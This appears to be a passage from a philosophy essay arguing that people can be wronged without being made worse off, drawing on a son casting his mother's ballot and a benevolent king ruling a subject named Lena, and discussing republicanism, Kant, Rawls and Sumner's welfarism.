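Someone can be wronged without being any worse off. Suppose a man finds his mother's postal ballot, fills it in exactly as she would have, and posts it. She had forgotten about the election and never learns what he did. Her life goes just as well as before, but he had no right to cast her vote. People can also be worse off without being wronged, for example when a storm sinks their boat.

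So even if Lena's welfare is complete, the king may still wrong her. Republicans say he does, because he dominates her, and Kant would say he denies her a right to help make the laws. Rawls's concern about self-respect is harder to apply, since no subject of the king ranks below any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. A hedonist can therefore believe that Lena lacks nothing good for her and still hold that nobody may rule her without her consent.

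A welfarist, who thinks that only welfare has ethical value in its own right, can't take this view. Sumner defends welfarism by asking whether we would value honesty or autonomy so highly if it made nobody's life better. By the same reasoning, a welfarist must say that giving Lena a vote would not be worth doing if it never improved anyone's life, including hers. He must therefore show that she is losing some welfare or accept that the king does nothing wrong. The mother's ballot counts against welfarism, because what her son did seems wrong although it harmed nobody. A welfarist can reply that we condemn it because sons who cast their mothers' votes usually do some harm. He can explain our dislike of despots in the same way, but then he has only the reliability argument against them, which doesn't apply to a perfect king.

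Whether Lena suffers a loss or a wrong also affects what the king could do about it. He could make up for a loss of welfare with a longer life or better music, and might leave her better off than Marta. He couldn't make up for a wrong that way, any more than the son could make up for taking the ballot by doing his mother's shopping. If his subjects knew all the facts, freely chose him and could dismiss him whenever they liked, their consent would probably mean that he wronged nobody, though he would no longer be a despot. Lena would still lack whatever Marta gains from running the harbour.
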